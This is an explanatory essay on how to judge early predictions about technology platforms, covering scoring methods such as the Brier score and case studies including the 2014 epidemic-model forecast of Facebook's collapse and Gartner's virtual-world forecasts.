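# Judging Early Predictions About New Technology Platforms

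## What a prediction about a platform claims

Technology forecasting means predicting what new machines, software and techniques will be able to do and how quickly they will spread. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) includes both in its definition, which covers a technology's invention, performance and "rate of diffusion". Platforms are hard to forecast. A platform is a product or service whose value depends on other people or firms using it or building on it: a social network, a virtual world, a cryptocurrency, or an AI service that other companies put inside their own products. Forecasts about a platform tend to come early, when few people have used it, and to include big numbers.

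A typical prediction, such as *this platform will have a billion users in ten years*, contains five claims and comes true only if all of them do.

1. The technology works.
2. People can afford it.
3. People want it.
4. Enough of them join for others to follow.
5. All this happens within the ten years.

If a forecaster thinks each of the five steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier steps have happened, the whole prediction has a probability of $0.8^5$, or about 33%. At 90% per step, the probability is about 59%. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about each step but still have to conclude that the whole prediction will probably fail.

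Mark Zuckerberg made a real prediction of this kind in October 2021, when Facebook, the company he founded, renamed itself Meta. He set out plans for a "metaverse", a successor to the mobile internet that people would feel present inside. In Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021), he hoped that "within the next decade, the metaverse will reach a billion people". He addressed price by promising to sell devices at or below cost, and the fourth step by promising low fees to the developers who would have to build the metaverse. Fortune (2021) reported the figure without the word "hope".

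The fourth step distinguishes platforms from products such as refrigerators. It depends on a network effect, the change in a product's value to each user as the number of other users changes. Gawer and Cusumano (2013), in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation*, distinguish direct effects, where users attract more users of the same kind, from indirect ones, where one group attracts another, as when Google's searchers attract advertisers. They also cite evidence that outside developers on mobile computing platforms attracted more developers only up to a point, after which crowding discouraged new ones from joining. When users leave, the platform also becomes a little less useful to those who stay.

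Adoption over time typically follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling. The logistic function is a common way to write it:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $K$ the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the moment when the platform reaches half its ceiling. Forecasters fit curves like this to early data and use them to predict later growth, but the early data contain almost no information about $K$. Suppose two platforms each have 100,000 users and roughly double every year at the start, but one has a ceiling of 10 million and the other a ceiling of 1 billion. After three years they have about 748,000 and 799,000 users, a gap that a small change in how a company counts its users could hide. After ten years they have about 9 million and 93 million.

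### Technology claims and adoption claims

A technology claim is a prediction about what a technology will be able to do, at what quality and cost, and by when. It combines the claims that the platform will work and that people will be able to afford it. An adoption claim is a prediction about how many people or firms will use the platform, how much they will use it, and by when. It combines the claims that people will want the platform and that enough of them will join.

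The economist Frank Knight made nearly the same distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), observing that a producer has to foresee both what the production process will physically yield and what buyers will want by the time it is finished. Much later another economist, Rosenberg, complained in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that a fixation on "Will it work?" had drawn attention away from everything that remains unknown once a technology works. His best example is the laser, which lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent on the grounds that light waves had never mattered to communications. They questioned what the laser was good for, not whether it would work. They did not anticipate optical fibre. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966.

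Either kind of claim can be wrong without the other, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives a historical forecast for each. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote about the future of chips in 1965, and the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk-sized research library in 1945.

| | Right on adoption | Wrong on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Right on technology | Moore, 1965: chips will get denser and cheaper, and people will have computers at home | AT&T, 1970: the video telephone works, and a million subscribers will have one by 1980 |
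| Wrong on technology | Bush, 1945: professionals will consult linked documents at their desks, on microfilm | Common view before 1950: computers will stay much as they are, and a few will satisfy the world |

AT&T's video telephone, the Picturephone, worked, but the company's forecast of its adoption was wrong. According to Young (2020), in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, the set sent voice over one telephone line and compressed video over two more. The mayor of Pittsburgh inaugurated the service in June 1970 by calling the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was about a block away. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. But the signal needed an amplifier every mile, there was no long-distance service, and users could see only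 other people who owned a Picturephone. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* puts the development cost at $500 million and describes the result as the Bell System's first major market failure. Video calls became ordinary decades later, on computers and phones that people had mostly bought for other reasons, so a 1970 prediction that the public would one day make video calls, with no number or date attached, would have been right.

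The computer forecast went wrong for a different reason. Thomas Watson, Sr., who ran IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers, and people have laughed at him since. Rosenberg partly defends him. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was over 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, and the market for a machine like that really was tiny. Watson failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become, and his error about demand followed from that. Adoption claims often depend on technology claims, so a wrong adoption forecast does not by itself show that somebody misjudged what people want. Uncertainty about a technology's performance is also linked to uncertainty about its market. Kline and Rosenberg argued that the bigger the change an innovation makes, the less anyone knows about either.

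Evidence can settle claims about feasibility faster than claims about adoption. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, Rosenberg notes, the British were running one that weighed four-tenths of a pound per horsepower, which was enough to refute the committee. An adoption claim has no such decisive test, so someone has to wait until the predicted date and count the users.

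### Risk and deep uncertainty

Knight is known mainly for another distinction. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unlike any other to belong to such a group. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* illustrates how people can know the odds with a die and a building. A perfect die is symmetrical, so the chance of rolling a six is one in six, and nobody needs to throw it thousands of times to find out. Nobody can calculate a building's chance of burning down in that way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires across many buildings. Neither method works for a new platform, because it has no such symmetry and there are no comparable records to count from.

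Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. This three-part definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study of very long-term planning. All three parts can apply to a young platform. Analysts may disagree about the model, such as whether people join because their friends have joined or because the price fell. Even if they agree on a model, they may be unable to assign probabilities to values of the ceiling $K$. An investor who wants profit and a founder who wants users may also disagree about whether the same outcome is a success.

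Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, lay out five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

- a future clear enough that nobody bothers to measure the doubt;
- several futures with probabilities;
- several futures that people can rank by likelihood but not put numbers on;
- several futures that people cannot even rank;
- a future about which people know only that they do not know.

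In a platform's first year or two, people seem able to list its possible futures but not to rank them by likelihood, whereas a die roll has known probabilities. Sometimes the list omits the future that matters. Guglielmo Marconi, for example, expected radio to carry private messages for steamship companies, newspapers and navies, but not to broadcast to the public.

A stated 70% about a platform is an opinion in numerical form. One could object that nobody has a probability to give under these conditions, but Knight thought that someone facing a one-off decision turns an opinion into odds anyway, then treats them like any other odds. He also thought that true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when grouped, so people can still check many such opinions together. Choosing what to do without relying on any one probability is a separate problem, for which Lempert and colleagues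 look for plans that perform tolerably across many futures.

### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be scored only if it has a date, a quantity, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the stated test for whether it came true. Most of the work goes into writing the criterion. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the public forecasting website Metaculus asks question writers to define every term, use a regularly published data source where possible, and plan for the source disappearing. The guidelines also include the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could give it a definite answer.

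Many serious predictions are worded too vaguely to judge easily. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants regularly selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, and an arbiter had to decide, because the bet didn't specify what counted as "regularly", as selling or as a restaurant.

Zuckerberg's prediction that the metaverse will reach a billion people has a quantity and a date, roughly October 2031, so in December 2026 it is not yet due. It has no probability and no criterion for what counts as reaching someone. "Reach" could mean that people try the metaverse once or that they go there every day. Meta's public explanation of the idea included familiar two-dimensional experiences on phones and computers, so a person playing an online game on a phone may already count. A scorable version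 might be: *in at least one calendar month before the end of October 2031, a billion people will enter a shared 3D space through a headset or smart glasses, according to companies' published user figures; probability 10%.* This is much narrower than the claim in the letter, and a person could reasonably believe either one without the other.

If companies do not publish user figures, forecasters use a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. They could use headset sales to estimate the number of headset users, or web searches to estimate the number of active accounts. Either proxy may become less accurate over time. Headset sales, for example, include headsets that people have stopped using.

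### Scoring a probability

A sensible starting point for any probability is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted outcome occurred. For the billion-user prediction, that is the share of platforms of similar promise and age that had a billion users ten years later. The base rate depends on which cases count as comparable, and there is no formula for choosing them. A forecaster who compares the newcomer with all consumer software will get a far lower number than one who compares it with social networks that already had 100 million users.

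Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. To grade individual forecasts as well, people often use the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over $n$ forecasts:

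$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that doesn't happen scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while one who gives it 0.6 scores 0.36. If the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The bolder forecast therefore scores 0.15 better when the event happens and 0.45 worse when it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

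Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* uses this version. The original, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and adds them, so its scores are twice as large. Brier tried it on ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that base rate and said 30% each time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The difference between 0.21 and 0.095 is a fair measure of what the actual forecasters added.

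The squaring matters because it rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Without the square, the expected penalty would be a straight line in $p$, and a forecaster who believed 60% would do best by announcing 100%.

The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's judgment. A 90% forecast can fail because the forecaster judged badly or because the one-in-ten chance came up, and one outcome isn't enough to tell which. Public predictions about platforms rarely include a probability, so for most of them a reader can check only the predicted number and date, and the direction and size of any error.

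### The choice of cases

Each prediction in the following sections has a date, was made in public, and was widely repeated. The predictions come from both enthusiasts and sceptics, because including only failed booms would make every sceptic look right.

People retell a forecast because it was spectacularly wrong or because somebody famous made it, and they forget the dull ones that turned out about right, so the forecasts we remember are not a random sample. They can show how a prediction goes wrong, but a failure rate has to come from larger audits of forecasts that were not chosen for their fame. Selection can also bias the direction of the errors. Rosenberg says he chose his anecdotes from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and nearly all of his forecasters expected too little. If he had chosen failed products like the Picturephone, his forecasters would have expected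 too much.

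## The 2014 prediction that Facebook would lose 80% of its users

In January 2014, two graduate students in mechanical engineering at Princeton University predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Facebook had reported 1.23 billion monthly users for December 2013. Their paper, *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (Cannarella and Spechler, 2014), treated joining a social network as catching a disease and leaving it as recovering. They fitted a disease model to ten years of Google searches for "Facebook" and extended the curve into the future. Science, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian all covered the paper within a week, according to *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)*, a post on Language Log, a blog run by linguists.

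Most claims about platform adoption come without any calculations. But Cannarella and Spechler published their equations, data source and fitted values, so a reader can find where the forecast went wrong.

### A disease model of joining and leaving

They started from the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick introduced in 1927 to describe epidemics. It divides a population of fixed size $N$ into three groups: susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). For a social network, $S$ is the people who might join, $I$ is the current users, and $R$ is the people who have left for good or refuse to join in the first place. Three equations describe how people move between the groups:

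$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta I S}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta I S}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how readily users recruit other people. Recruiting requires contact between a user and a potential user, so the number of new members depends on the product of $I$ and $S$. If nobody left, membership would follow an S-curve. The constant $\gamma$ is the rate at which users leave. If it is 0.02 per week, 2% of current users leave every week, whatever their friends are doing.

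Cannarella and Spechler thought this was wrong for social networks. A person with flu recovers after a fairly predictable time, but nobody joins a network planning to leave after a year. People lose interest when their friends lose interest. As support they cited research on mobile phone customers, who were more likely to leave a network if their contacts had already left. They therefore made leaving contagious too, and called the result the infectious recovery SIR model, or irSIR:

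$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta I S}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta I S}{N} - \frac{\nu I R}{N}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nu I R}{N}$$

The new constant $\nu$ measures how readily people who have left cause others to leave. Users also attract new users, so the network effect works in both directions. The model must start with a few people in $R$, because if that group is empty, no user ever leaves.

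### From MySpace to Facebook

Social networks rarely publish detailed histories of user activity, so Cannarella and Spechler used a proxy, the weekly number of Google searches for a network's name. They argued that searches were a better measure than registered accounts, since a person who has abandoned an account doesn't search for the site.

They had some evidence for this. Searches for MySpace, the largest social network before Facebook, rose in 2005, peaked between 2007 and 2008 and fell steadily from 2009 to 2011, which matches the network's known history. Searches for Facebook overtook searches for MySpace around April 2008, the month Facebook reportedly passed MySpace in worldwide web traffic. But both checks cover years when people mostly used social networks in a web browser, where they often reach a site by searching for its name.

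Cannarella and Spechler then tested the model on MySpace, which had already risen and fallen. MySpace was founded in 2003, peaked in 2008 at 75.9 million unique monthly visits in the United States, and had sunk into obscurity by 2011. The ordinary SIR model fit the search data only roughly. The irSIR model fit much better, reducing the sum of squared errors from about 16,700 to 4,330, a drop that Cannarella and Spechler round to 75%.

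Part of that improvement, though probably not most of it, comes from an extra adjustable number, the initial size of $R$. A more serious weakness is that they fitted the model to the whole rise and fall. The fit shows that the equations can describe a collapse after it has happened. To test whether the equations can predict one, they could have cut the data off in 2008, fitted the model to what remained, and compared its forecast with the next three years, but they went straight on to Facebook.

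Cannarella and Spechler first corrected the Facebook data for a jump in early October 2012, when searches for "Facebook" rose by about 20% in less than a week and stayed up. They judged that real interest could not have changed so suddenly and attributed the jump to an update to Google's search algorithm on 5 October. They multiplied every later value by 0.804 to remove the jump.

A smaller jump in searches for "Twitter" supports their view that Google's counting had changed. Still, they knew of no public explanation of how the update could have affected the counts, and according to the headline of the news article they cited, the update affected 0.3% of English-language queries. The counts fell during 2013 with or without the correction, because it multiplied all of that year's values by the same constant. But the correction lowered all of 2013 relative to earlier years, so it affected when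 the peak occurred and how far Facebook seemed to have already fallen from it.

They fitted the irSIR model to the corrected data and ran it forward. They defined the end of a network's life as the moment it falls to 20% of its peak. To gauge the uncertainty, they also looked for the earliest and latest collapses among curves whose squared error was at most 15% worse than the best. The table converts their fitted starting values for $R$ into people per billion.

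| Curve | Opposed to Facebook at the start, per billion people | Leaving rate $\nu$, per week | Squared error compared with the best fit | Falls to 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early bound | 1 | 0.082 | 14% higher | July 2014 |
| Best fit | 2,350 | 0.050 | | January 2015 |
| Late bound | 410,000 | 0.027 | 15% higher | February 2016 |

None of the three curves reaches 2017, the later date in the paper's conclusion and the one in the Guardian's headline. Cannarella and Spechler did argue that if Facebook's decline differed from the best fit, it would more likely be slower than faster. The data run to early 2014 and rule out very fast declines, but many slower ones would fit nearly as well. Cannarella and Spechler also noted that without the data from after 2012, the model would allow Facebook to stay the same size for ever.

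The second column shows that the search data barely constrain a crucial starting value, the number of people initially opposed to Facebook. It could be one in a billion or 410,000 in a billion, and the curve would fit the past almost equally well. On the best-fit curve, the number of leavers doubles about every 14 weeks once nearly everyone has joined. Leavers make up only about 1% of the population in autumn 2012, but 80% by January 2015. The whole forecast of a collapse therefore depends on treating one year of gently falling searches as the visible beginning of an exponential process.

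### Why the model could only predict a decline

Even perfect data would not have produced a forecast that Facebook would last. The equation for users can be rewritten as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{N}\left(\beta S - \nu R\right)$$

The network grows while $\beta S$ is larger than $\nu R$ and shrinks when it is smaller. People leave group $S$ but never enter it, and they enter group $R$ but never leave it, so $\beta S - \nu R$ keeps falling and stays negative once it becomes negative. The network also cannot settle at a constant size above zero, because $R$ would then grow exponentially and eventually exceed the whole population. The number of users must therefore fall to zero.

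Cannarella and Spechler looked for a condition that would protect a network from abandonment and found only one, that $R$ starts at exactly zero. They wrote that in their model "all OSNs are expected to eventually decline" (OSN is short for online social network), and presented this as an implication of the model. They could therefore fit the model to Facebook to estimate when it would collapse, but not to test whether it would, because the equations they chose already assumed that. The journalist Will Oremus made this point in Slate that same week, in a summary quoted by Language Log: anyone who assumes that Facebook is like MySpace and then adds a fancy model will find that Facebook is a lot like MySpace.

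In the model, the network loses all its users because people who leave can't return, not because leaving is contagious. The ordinary SIR model, in which leaving isn't contagious, also ends with no users for this reason.

Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, proved the result formally and then looked for the smallest change that would reverse it. They first showed that the irSIR model has two kinds of equilibrium, one with no users and one in which everybody is a user and nobody has ever left. The second is unstable, because a single person leaving is enough to start a decline. Even a network that recruits almost everyone will therefore lose all its users in this model. They pointed out that a tool such as email could realistically reach complete saturation. If fitted to email, the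 irSIR model would also give a date for its abandonment.

Their change was to let former users become open to joining again, at a rate $\alpha$. They called this the irSIRS model, with a second S because people return to the susceptible group. If $S$, $I$ and $R$ now stand for shares of the population, the equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I + \alpha R, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \nu I R, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \nu I R - \alpha R$$

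The last equation can be written as $R(\nu I - \alpha)$. The group of leavers stops growing when $\nu I = \alpha$, so the share of people using the network settles at

$$I^* = \frac{\alpha}{\nu}$$

as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\nu$. If it is equal or larger, everyone ends up a user. When the network is above this level, people leave faster than former users become available again. When it is below, the reverse happens and the network recovers. Cooney and colleagues also proved that the network ends up there from any starting point that has some people in all three groups.

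Their numerical example uses $\beta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 0.03$, and starts with 0.2% of the population as users and 0.2% as opponents. As weekly rates, these are close to the values Cannarella and Spechler found for MySpace. If nobody comes back ($\alpha = 0$), the network peaks around week 209 with 96% of the population and loses four-fifths of those users by about week 380. If each week 0.5% of former users become open to returning, the network settles at 17% of the population. At 1.5% a week it settles at half, and at 3% a week it keeps everyone. For return rates below about 2.1% a week, the number of users swings above and below its final level before settling.

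These networks all look alike while they are growing. At week 124, the network has between 49% and 50% of the population whatever the return rate. Early measurements are therefore as little help in estimating the return rate as they are in estimating an S-curve's ceiling. The paths separate only around the peak, and Facebook's searches had barely passed their apparent peak when Cannarella and Spechler made their forecast. The 2013 dip in searches could have been the start of a collapse or of a modest fall to a stable level.

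In a second extension, Cooney and colleagues had new people enter the population at the same rate as others left it. They were modeling networks aimed at one group, such as Facebook when it required a university email address and lost potential members to graduation. This turnover can also keep a network alive. With the same rates as before, the long-run share of users peaks at 62.5% when about 1.9% of the population is replaced each week. Faster turnover lowers the share because people leave the population before anyone recruits them.

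The irSIRS model is still not a good forecasting tool. It can produce any final size, so it needs an estimate of the return rate, and there is little to base one on until many people have left and some have had time to come back. But it does show that the Princeton forecast depended on the assumption that nobody who leaves Facebook ever returns, which had not been tested against its data.

### What happened to Facebook

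The best-fit curve showed Facebook falling to a fifth of its peak by January 2015. A fifth of the 1.23 billion monthly users it had in December 2013 would have been about 250 million people. Facebook grew instead, reporting 1.39 billion monthly users for December 2014 and 2.13 billion for December 2017, the end of the longest period the paper allows. The 2017 figure is more than eight times the predicted number.

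Later figures are harder to compare because Meta stopped publishing a count for Facebook alone after reporting 3.07 billion monthly users for December 2023. *La cifra de los 3.000 millones de usuarios de Facebook* (Qué!, 2026), an article on a Spanish news site, criticizes the continued use of three billion as a current figure. *Meta still has widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp at more than three billion users each.

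Meta now publishes a combined user count for its apps instead of a separate one for Facebook. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that 3.64 billion people use the company's apps each day. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, lists the apps as Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp and reports that the count grew 3% over a year. This count is daily, while the older Facebook count was monthly. It also includes people who use only WhatsApp, so it could keep rising while Facebook shrank. Zuckerberg said on the same call that engagement on Facebook was at an all-time high, but he didn't say how many users it had. The change doesn't affect the verdict on the 2014 forecast, because Facebook was still publishing its own count when the forecast fell due.

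The forecast was much closer to the truth for American teenagers. Cannarella and Spechler had pointed to reports that Facebook began losing younger users in 2013, and surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, support those reports. Pew found that 71% of American teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15, 51% in 2018 and 32% in 2022. This 55% fall over about seven years was slower and smaller than the forecast, but it was still large, and it would fit the idea that people leave because their friends have left. Facebook grew anyway because it was still gaining adult users around the world. The irSIR model assumes a single population in which anyone can influence anyone else, so it can't represent a network that loses American teenagers while gaining users elsewhere.

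### Facebook's reply and the trouble with proxies

Six days after the paper appeared, three of Facebook's data scientists, Mike Devlin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor, published a mock study of Princeton University. They applied what they called the "same robust methodology" to Google's data on Princeton, and Language Log reproduces the results. Princeton's share of papers in Google Scholar was falling, and on that trend its researchers would stop publishing by 2020. They also found that a university's undergraduate enrolment correlates with how often people search for it. Because searches for Princeton were declining, they concluded that it would lose half its students by 2018 and the rest by 2021. They also projected, from a decline in searches for "air", that the planet would run out of air by 2060.

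Princeton still has students, though the joke's forecast dates for its enrolment have passed. The most useful part of the joke is the step about enrolment. Big universities do attract more searches than small ones, but that correlation compares different universities at one time. It gives no reason to think that a university is losing its students when searches for it fall over the years. Google Trends, which supplied the data in both cases, also reports searches in relative terms. A word's score can drop simply because people have started using Google for many other things, which is a likely explanation for the decline of "air".

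Some readers thought Facebook's reply was unfair. In the comments on Language Log, Timothy Matias objected that university prestige and the supply of air have nothing to do with social engagement, and that Facebook could have refuted the paper with evidence if the paper was so bad. Another commenter, Boris, thought it more reasonable to use Google searches to model a social network than an institution much older than Google. They have a point, because people search for "Facebook" in order to use it, and Cannarella and Spechler had shown that searches tracked the rise and fall of MySpace. Nobody has similar evidence that searches for "air" track its supply.

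The way people reached the site seems to have changed. Someone who opens Facebook by tapping an app on a phone doesn't need to type its name into Google, so as people moved from computers to phones, searches could fall while use rose. The proxy had worked for MySpace, but MySpace peaked before most people had a smartphone. Facebook was already publishing its number of monthly active users every quarter. The main argument for using searches had been the problem of abandoned accounts, but this number excluded them, and it was still rising. When a proxy and a direct measurement move in opposite directions, a forecaster has to explain why before relying on the proxy.

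### Two Chinese networks and MySpace in 2007

A model can fail by chance on a single case such as Facebook, but a related forecast from the same year provides two more cases. Zhu and colleagues fitted a version of the irSIRS model to user data from two Chinese networks, Renren and Sina Weibo. Their version let former users return and included the creation and deletion of automated accounts. According to Cooney and colleagues, it predicted that active membership of both networks would soon fall.

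The forecast was right for Renren, a network that began among Chinese students and closely resembled Facebook. Its parent company raised about $740 million on the New York Stock Exchange in 2011 and sold the network in 2018 for $20 million in cash and some shares in the buyer.

Weibo, which is closer to Twitter, grew instead. It had about 176 million monthly users in December 2014. 凤凰网's *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results, gives 551 million for September 2026, of whom 254 million used it on an average day. Weibo's revenue was 7% lower than a year earlier, but the near-term loss of users that the model predicted did not happen. The same method produced the same forecast for both networks, yet one collapsed while Weibo's monthly users tripled. Two cases are too few to calculate a success rate, but they suggest that the shape of the early curve carried little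 information about which network would last.

Contagious leaving does happen, and Mixi, once a leading social network in Japan, is another sign of it alongside Renren and MySpace. Cooney and colleagues describe a study by Tanaka and colleagues of how Mixi lost its position to Facebook. In that study, the "recovered" group represents users of the new network, so each person who moves to Facebook makes it more attractive for friends on Mixi to follow. The irSIR model fitted this takeover better than the ordinary SIR model did. This reinterpretation also makes sense for MySpace, whose users had a better network to move to. Cannarella and Spechler's 2014 model of Facebook, however, included no rival network, so users simply stopped using Facebook.

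Seven years before the Princeton paper, commentators had made the opposite mistake. In a February 2007 Guardian column headlined "Will MySpace ever lose its monopoly?", Victor Keegan reported an argument by John Barrett, a writer for the website TechNewsWorld, that MySpace was on its way to becoming a natural monopoly. Barrett argued that users had put too much effort into their profiles for moving to be worth it, and that every new member made the network more valuable to the others. He gave no date, number or probability, so nobody can score the argument properly, but Facebook passed MySpace in worldwide traffic 14 months after the column.

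Barrett's reasoning about network effects was sound but incomplete. Users attracted other users, and profiles took work, but he didn't consider that the same ties could pull people away once their friends began to leave. News Corp, which had bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005, sold it for $35 million in 2011. Cannarella and Spechler later built the pull of departing friends into their equations, but they left out everything that brings people back or keeps them from leaving.

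## Forecasts of life in virtual worlds, 2007 and 2022

Two months after the Guardian column about MySpace's supposed monopoly, the research firm Gartner made a prediction about virtual worlds, which are computer-generated places that many people enter at once, each controlling a figure called an avatar. The best known in 2007 was Second Life, whose users built most of the scenery and sold each other land and clothes. In *Gartner Gets an Avatar*, Walk (2007) quotes the headline of Gartner's press release: "80 Percent of Active Internet Users Will Have A 'Second Life' in the Virtual ...".

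Gartner returned to the subject in February 2022, a few months after Facebook renamed itself Meta. Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 "25% of people will spend at least one hour a day in ..." for work, shopping, education, socialising or entertainment.

Both forecasts are adoption claims with a number and a date. The second is easier to check because it specifies how long people must spend in virtual worlds and its base is the whole human population. The first requires only that people "have" a second life, which could mean an avatar that someone made once and abandoned. Neither the 2022 release nor the 2007 coverage gives a method or a probability, so neither forecast can have a Brier score.

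### Counting second lives in 2011

iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011* reports that Gartner's 80% forecast covered virtual worlds in general, not only Second Life, and applied to Fortune 500 companies as well as individuals. Steve Prentice, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, held that virtual worlds were not games, but conceded that the population of non-game worlds was still small compared with that of multiplayer online games. Under his definition, the forecast required non-game worlds to grow from a small niche to include most internet users within five years.

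More than two billion people were online by the end of 2011, so 80% of them would have been at least 1.6 billion. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) repeated a much lower figure from the technology site GigaOm, 50 to 60 million. If that was 80% of active internet users, there were at most 75 million active users worldwide, when over a billion people were already online. The two readings differ by a factor of nearly 30, and the definition of "active" would have to explain the whole difference.

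Second Life fell far short of the larger number. Millions of people had registered by 2008, but only about 40,000 to 60,000 avatars were online at a time. To reach that number, virtual worlds would have needed almost twice the 845 million monthly users that Facebook had at the end of 2011.

Walk, who had coined the name Second Life while working at its maker, Linden Lab, thought the forecast was reasonable. He pointed to the rapid growth of Gaia Online, a site where teenagers dressed up avatars and chatted, and Club Penguin, a cartoon world for children. Sites like these made up much of the field. In 2008 nearly half of all avatars belonged to Neopets, where children looked after virtual pets. Even with these sites included, the total fell far short of 1.6 billion people, which is what the forecast's words ordinarily mean. The forecast may well have come true if Gartner meant 50 million.

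In 2008 the Pew Internet project and Elon University asked 1,196 people about a scenario for 2020 in which most well-equipped internet users would spend part of their day in virtual worlds or with digital additions to the real one. The briefing for the question included Gartner's 80% forecast. According to Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*, 56% mostly agreed with the scenario and 31% mostly disagreed. The 578 respondents the survey classed as experts split almost identically, 55% to 30%.

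Some of the dissenters gave good reasons. One was right to expect that gaming in 3D worlds would be bigger than ever by 2020, and to doubt that people would do their banking there when an ordinary website was easier.

### The arithmetic for 2026

"By 2026" could mean before the year began or before it ended, but the difference no longer matters because less than four weeks of the year remain.

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the forecast required

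$$0.25 \times 8.3 \text{ billion} \approx 2.1 \text{ billion people}$$

to spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, or more than 750 billion hours a year between them.

A strict definition counts only immersive shared worlds that people enter with a headset. Meta's version, Horizon Worlds, was the centrepiece of Zuckerberg's plans. In January 2026, Vanian reported in *Meta's VR layoffs, studio closures underscore Zuckerberg's massive pivot to AI* that it had never drawn more than a couple of hundred thousand users a month. Even if all of them had spent an hour there every day, they would be only about one ten-thousandth of the number of people Gartner's forecast required. Other companies' immersive worlds would have to be thousands of times larger than Horizon to change the result.

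Under a loose definition that allows any device and includes games, the obvious candidate is Roblox, where people play games made by other users, mostly on ordinary screens. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%*, calls it the world's biggest game platform and reports an average of 138 million daily users for July to September 2026, or 1.7% of the world's population. This count is generous because some daily users leave within an hour and some people have more than one account.

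Hours provide a second check. TSOH Investment Research (2026), in *Roblox*, puts the time people spent on Roblox over a year at about 135 billion hours, compared with about 195 billion on Netflix. Gartner's forecast therefore required nearly four times as much time as people spend on Netflix. If Roblox's hours had been shared out so that each person got exactly one a day, 370 million people could have met the threshold, or 4.5% of the world. In practice fewer people use far more time each. Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 151.5 million daily users and 39.6 billion hours for the busiest quarter of that year, which works out as

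$$\frac{39.6 \text{ billion hours}}{151.5 \text{ million users} \times 92 \text{ days}} \approx 2.8 \text{ hours per user per day}$$

Epic Games does not regularly publish daily user numbers for Fortnite, an online shooting game that also hosts concerts and worlds made by its players. But if Roblox is the biggest platform, Fortnite has at most the same 138 million daily users. If it has that many and nobody plays both, the two platforms together reach 276 million people, or 3.3% of the world's population. Gartner's forecast would have required about 15 platforms the size of Roblox with no users in common.

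### How an elastic definition protects a forecast

The 2022 forecast failed under both definitions, but its wording allows others. Gartner defined a metaverse as a "collective virtual shared space" that merges physical and digital reality, persists when people leave and offers "enhanced immersive experiences". Gartner also called the space "device independent", so a person could enter it on a tablet. Marty Resnick, the analyst quoted in the release, expected activities such as attending virtual classes and buying digital land to move from separate environments into a single one. Gartner also expected an economy running on digital currencies and NFTs, which are blockchain records of who owns a digital item.

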